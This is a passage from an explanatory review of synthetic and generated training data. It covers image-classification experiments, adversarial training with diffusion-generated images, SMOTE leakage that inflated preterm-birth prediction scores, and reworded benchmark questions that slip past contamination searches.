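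The factor 2α/(1+α) is twice the share of generated images in the training set, because a mismatch can have two effects. It can make the chosen classifier look better on the mixed training set than it is on real images, and it can make the best available classifier look worse than it is. Each effect is at most the generated share, α/(1+α), times M times the distance.

Adding images therefore raises the mismatch term and lowers the sample-size term. If M = 1, δ = 0.05 and α = 1, the factor 2α/(1+α) is 1, so the mismatch term equals the distance. With 45,000 real images, adding an equal number of generated ones lowers the sample-size term from 0.0082 to 0.0058. Without the last three terms, the bound improves only if the distance is less than this reduction of about 0.0024.

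With 450 real images, the same term falls from 0.082 to 0.058, so the limit on the distance is about 0.024, ten times higher. By this measure, generated data should help most when real data is scarce. But a generator trained on 450 images will probably match real images less well than one trained on 45,000, and the larger distance may cancel the benefit. Generating far more images doesn't raise the limit much. With 45,000 real images, it stays below 0.0041 however large α becomes.

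The bound also limits how much generated data can help. A classifier cannot go below the lowest risk achievable by any classifier of its kind, so one already close to that level has little to gain.

### Why the bound cannot predict accuracy

The calculation leaves out the stability and dependence terms because nobody knows how large they are for these networks. Stability, β, is the most that replacing one training example can change the loss on any input. When the loss counts errors, one replacement could turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the only guaranteed value of β is 1. With β = 1, 45,000 real images and α = 1, the first part of the stability term alone is about 184. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the full bound gives no useful number.

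Even a much tighter bound would not show which of two classifiers is better, because it only puts an upper limit on each one's excess risk, and that limit can rise while the error falls. Kua and Song therefore use the bound to interpret trends and do not claim that it predicts the size or even the direction of a change in accuracy.

Kua and Song's measurements show how far apart the bound and the results can be. The total variation distance between real and generated images is too hard to compute directly, but a classifier can give a minimum value for it. Misclassifying an image is an event, so the classifier's error rates on real and generated images cannot differ by more than the distance. For each generator, Kua and Song took the largest gap in error rates among 36 classifiers, which covered all four networks and nine mixing ratios.

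| Data set | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| BloodMNIST | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

These are estimated minimums, and the true distances may be much larger. Even the smallest gap on CIFAR-10, 0.03, is more than ten times the limit of 0.0024. By the simplified calculation, adding one VP-SDE image per real image should raise the ceiling by about 0.028. In the experiment, three of the four networks improved in accuracy by 2.8 to 4.2 percentage points.

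### Where the generated images helped

The gains were largest on the two CIFAR sets. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The "ordinary copies" are transformed real images. The generator columns show whichever generator did best on the test set, which slightly overstates the benefit of generated images.

| Data set and network | Real only | Ordinary copies, α = 1 | Best generator, α = 1 | Best generator, α = 8 |
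|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.9 | 95.1 | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 87.7 | 89.7 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 85.4 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt-V2 | 82.5 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 77.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 58.7 | 61.3 | 63.1 | 73.1 |
| CIFAR-100, Swin-T | 58.7 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9 | 46.6 | 51.4 | 66.4 |

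ConvNeXt-V2, the weakest network on CIFAR-100, gained over 24 points when eight VP-SDE images were added per real image, while ResNet-18, the strongest, gained less than half a point from its best generator. Judging by error rates, classifiers could tell the VAE's images from real ones most easily. On the CIFAR sets, the VAE always gave worse results than the other three generators with the same network and mixing ratio.

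BloodMNIST fits this pattern on a smaller scale. The detected gaps for VP-SDE and flow matching were only 0.01, and their images almost always helped, by up to 1.2 points, while images from DDPM and the VAE made little difference. On MNIST, every network was already at least 99% accurate, so there was almost nothing to gain, and DDPM images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.0% at α = 8.

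On Fashion-MNIST, the gaps were too similar to rank the generators, and most changes in accuracy were small. DermaMNIST is a clearer exception. ResNet-18 was the most accurate network there but also gained the most, rising from 78.4% to 82.8% with eight VP-SDE images per real one. The other networks mostly lost accuracy. The VAE and DDPM had the same detected gap of 0.40, but at α = 8 DDPM lowered ViT's accuracy by five points, while the VAE left it almost unchanged.

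The skin-lesion results are harder to interpret because the added images changed the class balance. One class makes up 67% of the real images, but Kua and Song generated equal numbers for all seven classes, so at α = 8 that class's share of the training set falls to about 20%. The test set keeps the original proportions. This mismatch cannot fully explain why DDPM images lowered accuracy, because the ordinary copies were balanced in the same way and improved it.

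Some of the link between gaps and gains may also come from shared measurements, because Kua and Song calculated both partly from the same classifiers' test errors. They had only four generators per data set, which is another reason for caution about the link.

### Comparing at an equal training budget

Kua and Song trained each classifier for a fixed number of epochs. With eight generated images per real one, an epoch contains nine times as many images and takes nine times as many training steps. On the CIFAR sets, 100 epochs take about 35,000 steps without generated images and 316,000 with them. A network that had not finished learning after 35,000 steps might improve just by training for longer.

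Kua and Song made a comparison set without a generator by applying ordinary operations, such as rotations and colour changes, to real training images. They added as many of these altered copies as they had added generated images, and trained the classifier for the same number of steps. They report that this ordinary augmentation reached most of the largest gains.

On the CIFAR sets at α = 1, ordinary copies gave the three weaker networks between 47% and 74% of the gain from the best generator. Generated images therefore helped those networks beyond the effect of extra training, and they also produced the networks' highest accuracy of any method. For ResNet-18, ordinary copies raised accuracy slightly at α = 1, while every generator lowered it. On DermaMNIST at α = 8, ordinary copies beat every generator for the three weaker networks.

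Matching the number of classifier training steps doesn't account for the compute used to train the generator. Each CIFAR generator processed 9 million images during training, twice as many as a classifier trained on the real images alone for 100 epochs. Ordinary transformations need no such training. A developer should compare total compute and also train a classifier on only the real data for the longer schedule, to see how much the additional steps achieve without added images.

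Kua and Song also tested the effect of having less real data. With only 9,000 real CIFAR-10 images, adding an equal number of VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.2% to 86.3%, although the same ratio had lowered it slightly with 45,000. Adding ordinary copies raised it more, to 87.3%. For ConvNeXt-V2 on CIFAR-100, having less real data reduced the benefit. VP-SDE images at α = 1 added 9.5 points with the full set but only 2.4 with a fifth of it, and the detected gap for that generator rose from 0.08 to 0.31. Some of the decline may come from shorter training, since the generators in these runs also trained on fewer images in total.

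### Searching the generator's own training data

A developer who can obtain the outside images a generator was trained on can more simply search them for relevant examples and train on those. The generator can be said to add something to its training data only if training on its images works better than training on the retrieved ones.

*Image retrieval outperforms diffusion models on data augmentation* (Burg, Wenzel and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of generating images with a diffusion model against retrieving images from that model's training data. Adapting the model to the target data worked better than prompting alone, but retrieving the nearest matches worked better than either.

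In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to larger training sets and five recognition tasks. They point out that earlier studies often compared generated images chosen for a task with real images not chosen for it, so an apparent advantage of generated images could have come from the selection.

The study compared images generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early text-to-image generator, with real images from its training source, LAION-2B, which contains about two billion captioned web images. For each class, it either generated images from captions or retrieved real images whose captions or contents matched the class name. It filtered both sets in the same way, removed retrieved images that duplicated test images, and used each set to fine-tune CLIP, an image classifier already pretrained on LAION-2B.

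The largest difference between generated and retrieved images was in recognising aircraft models. Geng and colleagues measured the quality of CLIP's features by training a linear classifier on them with the benchmark's own training images. Accuracy was 64.9% before CLIP was fine-tuned, 68.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 generated images and 82.7% after fine-tuning on 139,000 retrieved ones. It took 500,000 generated images to match the accuracy from 15,000 retrieved ones.

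Retrieved images matched or beat an equal number of generated ones on all five tasks. On some tasks, such as ImageNet, generated images lowered CLIP's accuracy when it classified without the extra linear layer. Adding generated aircraft images to the full retrieved set gave worse results than using the retrieved set alone.

To find out why, Geng and colleagues added noise to the retrieved pictures and used Stable Diffusion to remove it. This kept most of each picture's content but introduced the generator's characteristic flaws. On aircraft, any amount of this processing lowered accuracy. The processed pictures still produced better classifiers than fully generated ones, so the flaws explain only part of the difference. Errors in content also matter. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but the generated ones often had the wrong number or arrangement of engines.

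A classifier may learn to rely on flaws in the generated images. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording which pixels a generator has edited and penalising the classifier when its answer depends on them. This works when the generator edits the background and leaves the real object intact, but not when the aircraft is entirely generated.

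Geng and colleagues' retrieval experiments tested accuracy rather than robustness, and they used only early versions of Stable Diffusion because no other modern text-to-image generator had public training data at the time. Retrieval is impossible when a generator's training data is private, and it can fail when the outside collection contains little of what the developer needs. Geng and colleagues cite an earlier medical study in which images from an adapted Stable Diffusion were better for training than medical images retrieved from LAION.

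### Injuries and welds

Developers most want a generator's help with specialised images, because real examples are scarce and expensive. Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, studied photographs of simulated injuries on actors and medical manikins. Four hours of setup and photography typically yielded only 8 to 16 usable pictures. They had 362 pictures of 211 people or manikins, and put all pictures of the same subject in either the training set or the validation set.

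They expanded the training set to 2,000 images per class with AugMix, which blends randomly transformed copies of a picture, and with seven generative methods. StyleGAN2 was trained directly on the injury pictures, while the other generators started from pretrained models. They measured macro-recall, the share of each class that the classifier identifies correctly, averaged over the classes.

No generative method beat AugMix on all five injury tasks. With ResNet-50 classifiers, IP-Adapter, which creates variations of a reference picture, ranged from 32.6 points better than AugMix on head injuries to 4.2 points worse on leg injuries. OpenAI's gpt-image-1.5, which Zhang and colleagues did not adapt to the injury pictures, was worse than AugMix on four tasks, by up to 26.9 points.

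One result favours generation more than the overall conclusion suggests. A method that adapted Stable Diffusion to the injuries and then used it to alter real pictures beat AugMix on four tasks and trailed it by 0.9 points on the fifth. But each task had a single validation split of roughly 110 pictures, and the repeated runs changed only the added images, so differences of a few points could easily reverse with another split.

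Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the generated injuries were too easy. They selected about 50 good examples from each of several methods and gave them to classifiers trained with AugMix. Recall was 11% to 45% higher on these than on comparable real pictures. Many generated injuries were clean, well lit and seen from a convenient angle, whereas dirt or a bad angle obscured many of the real ones. Choosing the clearest examples by hand may have made the difference larger. Another problem was that StyleGAN2 sometimes nearly copied its training pictures.

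The paper repeats the comparison on photographs of robotic welds, starting with 500 real images per class. AugMix reached a macro-recall of 80.5%, and the five generative methods reached between 75.4% and 77.8%. By the paper's description, a classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class scored 77.5%. The generative methods came close to this with a quarter of the real images, but without a score for the 500 real images alone, it is unclear how much the generated images contributed.

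### Training on generated data again and again

All these experiments add generated images once. If developers train each new generator on the output of the previous one, errors can build up and the range of outputs can shrink, which is called model collapse. The risk of collapse depends heavily on whether the generated data replaces the real data or accumulates alongside it.

A simple generator shows the difference. Suppose it fits a normal distribution to n real numbers with variance σ², by taking their average and their mean squared distance from that average, and then draws n new numbers from the fitted distribution. The fitted variance is slightly too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n, because the numbers lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. If the new numbers replace the old ones each time, the expected variance after k fits is

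σ² · (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

With n = 100, it falls to about 37% of the original after 100 fits and below 1% after 500. Rare values disappear first, and later fits have no real data to recover them from.

Now suppose that the developer keeps the real numbers and every generated batch, and fits each new distribution to all of them together. The expected variance after k fits becomes

σ² · (1 − 1/n) · (1 − 1/(4n)) · … · (1 − 1/(k²n))

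With n = 100, this never falls below 98% of the original, however many rounds follow. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the losses shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The training set also grows every round, so training takes more computing.

Image generators also make errors that this model leaves out, such as putting the wrong engines on aircraft, and keeping the old data does not correct those errors. The calculation therefore doesn't show that accumulation is safe for image generators. Kua and Song's losses on skin lesions and digits came from a single round of adding generated images, with all the real images kept.

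## Generated images in adversarial training

Generated images add little to the accuracy of classifiers that already do well on ordinary pictures. They have helped much more in adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that are designed to cause errors. Between 2020 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without outside data rose from about 57% to 74%, and much of that rise came from generated images.

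### Training against the worst case

Adversarial perturbations are often too small for people to notice. In most research on CIFAR-10, each colour value can change by at most 8 in either direction, on a scale from 0 to 255. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value.

Adversarial training solves the same min-max problem as Sensei, but with this limit on δ in place of the ranges for rotations and shifts. Instead of a genetic search, it uses the gradient of the loss L, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step, usually about ten times:

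δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

Each step moves every pixel value by α and then reduces any change larger than the limit ε to ε. The network trains on the resulting image with the original label. A common variant, TRADES, trains on the clean image and adds a penalty when the prediction changes under attack.

### Robust overfitting

Long training rarely harms an ordinary network's accuracy on new pictures, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does serious harm in adversarial training. They named this effect robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, their network's error on attacked test pictures fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while its error on attacked training pictures kept falling. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation size, the error on attacked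 test pictures rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

With early stopping, plain PGD training matched newer methods, reaching an error of 43.2% against the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Both figures are slightly too low because the checkpoints were chosen by their test scores, which is leakage. Cutout and other standard remedies for overfitting did no better than early stopping. The one partial exception used additional unlabelled images, which suggests that a shortage of data is part of the problem.

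### Why robust learning can need more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already argued for such a shortage. They analysed a simple model with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, and d features:

x = y · μ + noise, where ‖μ‖ = √d

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each feature, and σ grows no faster than d^(1/4). A simple classifier averages y · x over its n training examples to get weights w, and predicts the sign of w · x.

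The weights contain random errors because n is limited. On an ordinary input, the effects of these errors mostly cancel across the features. An attacker can choose which direction to change each feature so that the effects add up, which lowers the correct class's score by ε · Σ|wⱼ|.

For example, suppose every entry of μ is 1, with d = 1,000,000, σ = 15.8 and ε = 0.25. A classifier trained on one example classifies over 99.9% of ordinary inputs correctly but almost no attacked ones. With ten examples, it classifies about 42% of attacked inputs correctly, and with twenty, over 99.9%.

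Schmidt and colleagues proved that about ε²√d examples are enough for robust learning in this model, and that no learning method works with fewer than about ε²√d / log d. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy for any d. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so at the same ε, seven times as many examples would be enough for robust learning.

Real photographs don't follow this model, and the result depends heavily on the kind of data. In a second model, every feature is either 1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes a small attack, so a classifier that does this needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. Handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, are closer to this second model, and networks had already reached about 90% robust accuracy on them. The theory makes a data shortage on CIFAR-10 plausible but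 doesn't show how large it is.

*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in similar models, more training data can widen the gap in error on clean inputs between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might succeed on inputs where the one used failed. To make weak testing less common, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined two new versions of PGD with two existing attacks into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning by the tester. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 published models. In all but one case, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%.

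*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Using the same attacks makes results comparable, but developers who try many defences and keep the one with the highest score may select one that happens to defeat only these four. A defence can do this by making the gradient useless for finding harmful changes to an image, even though such changes still exist. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of diffusion-based defences for this reason.

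*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) explains that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness or on optimisation at test time. The remaining adversarially trained classifiers are less likely to have this problem. But developers have compared these classifiers for years on the same four attacks and the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and they train them with PGD, which is closely related to two of those attacks. A high score is good evidence of robustness to one well-studied kind of change.

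### From unlabelled photographs to generated images

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) added 500,000 real pictures to adversarial training. The pictures came unlabelled from 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and an ordinary classifier labelled them. Ordinary training on the same pictures gave 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, so the extra pictures gave no robustness without adversarial training.

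The institution that hosted the collection later withdrew it because it contained offensive images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) replaced the collection with images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) kept nearly the same training procedure but used a newer diffusion model. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) determined how to divide computing between a larger network and more images.

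| Added images | Robust accuracy without | Robust accuracy with | Clean accuracy without | Clean accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 real, unlabelled (2019) | 55.4% | 62.5% | 84.9% | 89.7% |
| 100 million generated (2021) | 57.1% | 66.1% | 85.3% | 88.7% |
| 50 million generated (2023) | 57.1% | 70.7% | 85.3% | 93.3% |
| 300 million generated (2024) | – | 73.7% | – | 93.7% |

Carmon and colleagues measured robust accuracy with PGD and similar attacks, which tend to give higher figures than AutoAttack, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the others. The 2021 and 2023 results share a baseline, a network of the same design that earlier researchers trained for far fewer epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues compared their network with Wang and colleagues' rather than with one trained only on real images.

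### Data, network size and training time

The best results also used large networks and long training. Gowal and colleagues report results that separate the effect of generated images from that of network size. Without generated images, using a large network instead of a medium one raised robust accuracy from 54.4% to 57.1%. Adding a million generated images raised it by a little over 6 points for either network, so the medium network with generated images had higher robust accuracy than the large one without them.

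Wang and colleagues varied the number of generated images while keeping the medium network and the number of training steps the same. They used a validation set to choose the best epoch.

| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best epoch | Robust accuracy at last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

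Robust overfitting disappeared at about 500,000 images, and using a hundred times as many gained less than 2 points. The million-image set had an extra advantage because Wang and colleagues kept only the 20% of a larger set that a classifier labelled most confidently. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) drew its million images at random to avoid possible bias from this selection.

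Longer training helps only when there is enough data. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%. Without generated images, training for 800 epochs instead of 400 lowered it from 54.6% to 53.1%, even when measured at the best epoch.

The gain from 54.4% to 70.7%, Wang and colleagues' best result, can therefore be roughly divided by cause. About 10 of the 16 points came from generated images at a fixed training length, under 3 from longer training with larger batches, and 3.5 from the large network, which also trained somewhat longer. The last two gains depend on the first, so the shares would differ if the changes were made in another order.

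Wang and colleagues also chose settings such as the weight of the TRADES penalty by their test accuracy. This too leaks information from the test set, but neighbouring settings mostly differed by a few tenths of a point, far too little to explain a gain of 10 points.

### Why an imperfect generator is enough

Adversarial training leaves far more room for improvement than ordinary training. When Wang and colleagues trained without generated images, robust accuracy was nearly 60 percentage points higher on training images than on test images by the last epoch. Extra examples can shrink this gap enough to outweigh the harm from training on somewhat unrealistic images.

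Label accuracy also matters less for the extra images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part, which measures whether predictions change under attack. Only the accuracy part needs labels, and an ordinary classifier already has good accuracy. A generated image of a frog can therefore help train the network to be stable even if the image is imperfect. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number pictures, Carmon and colleagues gained at most 1 point by replacing the classifier's labels with the true ones.

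In an extreme version of this idea, Gowal and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images from it. Adding these images still raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points when real images made up 80% of each batch. They also proved that, for a network with unlimited capacity, the generator has to cover all realistic images but doesn't have to match the real distribution. The classifier that supplies the labels has to be accurate on those images, and the generator must not produce images that are adversarial for that classifier. Realism still matters in practice because real networks have limited capacity.

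How much image quality matters is less clear. When Wang and colleagues ran their diffusion model for 5 steps instead of 20, the images got worse, with the Fréchet inception distance rising from 1.8 to 35.5. Robust accuracy fell from 63.4% to 57.8%, still above the 54.4% reached without generated images. But in Gowal and colleagues' comparison of generators, StyleGAN2 had a lower distance than the diffusion model (2.6 against 3.2) and yet gave lower robust accuracy (58.2% against 60.7%). Its images also showed slight signs of copying the training set. Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the main reason generated data works.

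The CIFAR-10 generators learned only from the 50,000 real images. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound on sample size applies to every learning method, including one that first trains a generator. If CIFAR-10 were too small for 70% robust accuracy, generated images could not have made up for the missing data. Their success implies that adversarial training had been making poor use of the real images.

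Huang and colleagues' own method supports this. They trained a classifier to match the internal features of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, without adding generated images. Robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 84.6% to 89.2%. The diffusion model had evidently learned useful features that the classifier had missed.

A generator trained on outside data can improve robustness much more. On TinyImageNet, a network trained without generated images reached 21.6% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues raised this to 23.4% with a generator trained only on TinyImageNet and to 31.3% with one trained on the much larger ImageNet. The two runs mixed real and generated images in different proportions, but about four-fifths of the 9.7-point gain probably came from the outside data.

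### Perturbations not used in training

All these networks were trained against changes with a limit on each value. An attacker could instead limit the overall size of the change, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδⱼ²), and alter a few values a lot. Huang and colleagues trained networks only on changes with the per-value limit, then tested them on changes with the overall limit.

| CIFAR-10 network | Generated images | Trained kind (limit on each value) | Other kind (limit on overall size) |
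|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | None | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.7% | 69.8% |

The columns use different limits, so only the changes down each column are meaningful. Up to 20 million generated images, about two-thirds of the gain on the kind of perturbation used in training carried over to the other kind, though the first network has a slightly different design. Finally, using a larger network and more images added over 3 points on the trained kind and nothing on the other.

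Training on the right perturbation mattered more than adding images. Wang and colleagues list a WRN-34-10 that earlier researchers trained directly on the second kind of perturbation, without generated images. It reached 73.7% at almost the same limit, higher than any network in the table.

On ImageNet, robustness to one kind of adversarial perturbation did not reliably transfer to another. Huang and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the training of two pretrained networks. Both improved by 3 to 5 points on the kind of perturbation used in training. On the other kind, one network gained 3.5 points, while the other, a vision transformer, fell from 53.3% to 50.8%. Robustness to adversarial changes is also weak evidence of robustness to fog or blur, which alter pictures in quite different ways.

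### A possible ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.7% still exceeded the best result in Huang and colleagues' February 2026 comparison, a vision transformer with 72.0% robust and 95.1% clean accuracy. The leaderboard shows only part of the clean accuracy lost to robustness because it includes no ordinary models for comparison. *VanillaBench* (2026) adds them and reports that recent robust models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy but still trail ordinary models substantially, especially on harder data sets such as CIFAR-100.

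To estimate how far more computing could take robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and fitted their losses to formulas such as

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. B and E also depend on the quality of the generated images. The formulas helped identify more efficient settings, and a network less than a third the size of Wang and colleagues' best reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same amount of computing. But the fitted curve levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality, although this is a long extrapolation from networks that score below 74%.

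Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the team's best network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 no longer showed a recognisable example of the labelled class, and some clearly showed a different class. If people classified all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only three raters on one team, who also made mistakes on the clean versions of these pictures. Their accuracy was about 64% on the attacked pictures and 25% higher on the clean ones. If the 25% is in percentage points, about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lost were not caused by the attack.

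The benchmark still includes invalid pictures, whose labels no longer fit, and it marks a network wrong for rejecting those labels. Leaving these pictures out raised the best network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The team's preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can also produce such pictures, which teach the network wrong labels. The team estimates that reaching human-level robustness with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024, so generating more images is not a practical way to reach that level.

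## Copies of test items in the training set

The CIFAR-10 generators learned only from training images, so their pictures brought no information about the test images into training. Developers don't always separate training and test data this strictly, and generated data can then carry test answers into training even if no training example exactly copies a test item.

### Oversampling before the split

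Medical data sets often contain few examples of the condition that doctors want to predict. Oversampling adds synthetic examples of the rarer class until the classes are about equal. A popular method, SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique), takes a real example a from the rarer class and one of its nearest neighbours b from the same class, and computes

new point = a + u(b − a)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, and a and b are lists of measurements. The new point lies on the straight line between a and b. For example, (2, 10) and (6, 14) give (3, 11) when u is 0.25.

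A developer who splits the data first and then oversamples only the training part keeps the test set independent. Oversampling before the split spreads related points across both parts. For example, the synthetic point (3, 11) may land in the test set while (2, 10) and (6, 14) land in the training set, so the test point lies directly between two training points with the same label. If the real point (2, 10) is in the test set instead, the nearby synthetic point (3, 11) may be in the training set. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point could label both test points correctly without learning anything about the condition.

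Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed that applying SMOTE before the train-test split can inflate test scores even when the data contain nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 random points with five features each and labelled a random 10% as positive. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The test AUC was 0.95 when they applied SMOTE before the split, 0.48 when they applied it after, and 0.49 without it.

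### Near-perfect predictions of preterm birth

The same mistake probably explains a series of near-perfect results in predicting preterm birth. Many studies reported such results using a public database from 2008, which holds recordings of the uterus's electrical activity from 300 pregnancies (262 ended at term and 38 early). Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that 11 of these studies had oversampled before splitting the data, so they rebuilt each method and tested it with oversampling before and after the split.

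The table covers the six studies that reported an AUC for all recordings. ADASYN is a variant of SMOTE.

| Classifier and method | Published AUC | Rebuilt, oversampling before split | Rebuilt, oversampling after split | Rebuilt, no oversampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, SMOTE | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| AdaBoost, SMOTE | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Random forest, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
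| Neural network, SMOTE | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Support vector machine, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Quadratic discriminant, ADASYN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

With the steps in the right order, the 11 rebuilt methods had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.62, so most were little better than guessing. Oversampling still raised AUC slightly, by 0.02 to 0.11.

The small number of real cases helps explain the size of the error. Vandewiele and colleagues used 298 of the recordings, 38 of them preterm, so balancing the classes takes about 222 synthetic examples. SMOTE makes each synthetic example from two real ones, so each real preterm recording contributes to nearly 12 on average. If the developer then holds out a random tenth of the data for testing, the training set contains about ten or eleven synthetic examples made partly from each preterm recording in the test set.

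Vandewiele and colleagues had to guess some details of the original methods, so the close match between published and rebuilt scores is strong but indirect evidence. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) instead checks whether reported scores are possible. A small data set can produce only certain combinations of scores, and five-fold cross-validation (which tests on each fifth of the data in turn) on the original recordings could not have produced the preterm-birth scores checked in the paper.

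One reviewer told Vandewiele and colleagues that the errors were quite obvious, but other reviewers, some at high-profile journals, had approved papers containing them.

### Reworded benchmark questions

A reworded test question is the language-model equivalent of an interpolated point. Developers usually look for test questions in their training text by searching for shared strings. The GPT-3 team treated a shared run of 13 words as contamination, and the GPT-4 team used a shared run of 50 characters.

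Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that light rewording can hide a copied test item from a search for shared runs of ten words. One problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day." In the reworded version, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", and the rest of the problem changes in the same way. The numbers, steps and answer stay the same, but the search finds no match.

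Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword the questions in three benchmarks, trained small models on the reworded questions, and tested those models on the originals.

| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |

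GPT-4, a far larger model, scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time. Even training CodeLlama on solutions translated into C raised its score to 48.2.

The models trained on a rewording of every test question, for 16 epochs on MMLU, which is much more exposure than accidental leakage would normally give. Because no test questions were held out, the scores cannot show whether the models also learned anything that would help with new questions.

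The study also found accidental overlap in generated data. CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5, contained rewordings of 12.8% of HumanEval's problems. HumanEval may have been in GPT-3.5's training data, or GPT-3.5 may have written the same elementary exercises independently. The effect on a model trained on CodeAlpaca could be similar either way.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting the exact test questions still leaves paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic data that point to the answers. Better search tools can find some of this material. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which searches huge text collections for approximate matches, lists 36 benchmark items that only its approximate search flagged, and manual checks confirmed that several were contaminated.

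### Equivalent problems in a real training corpus

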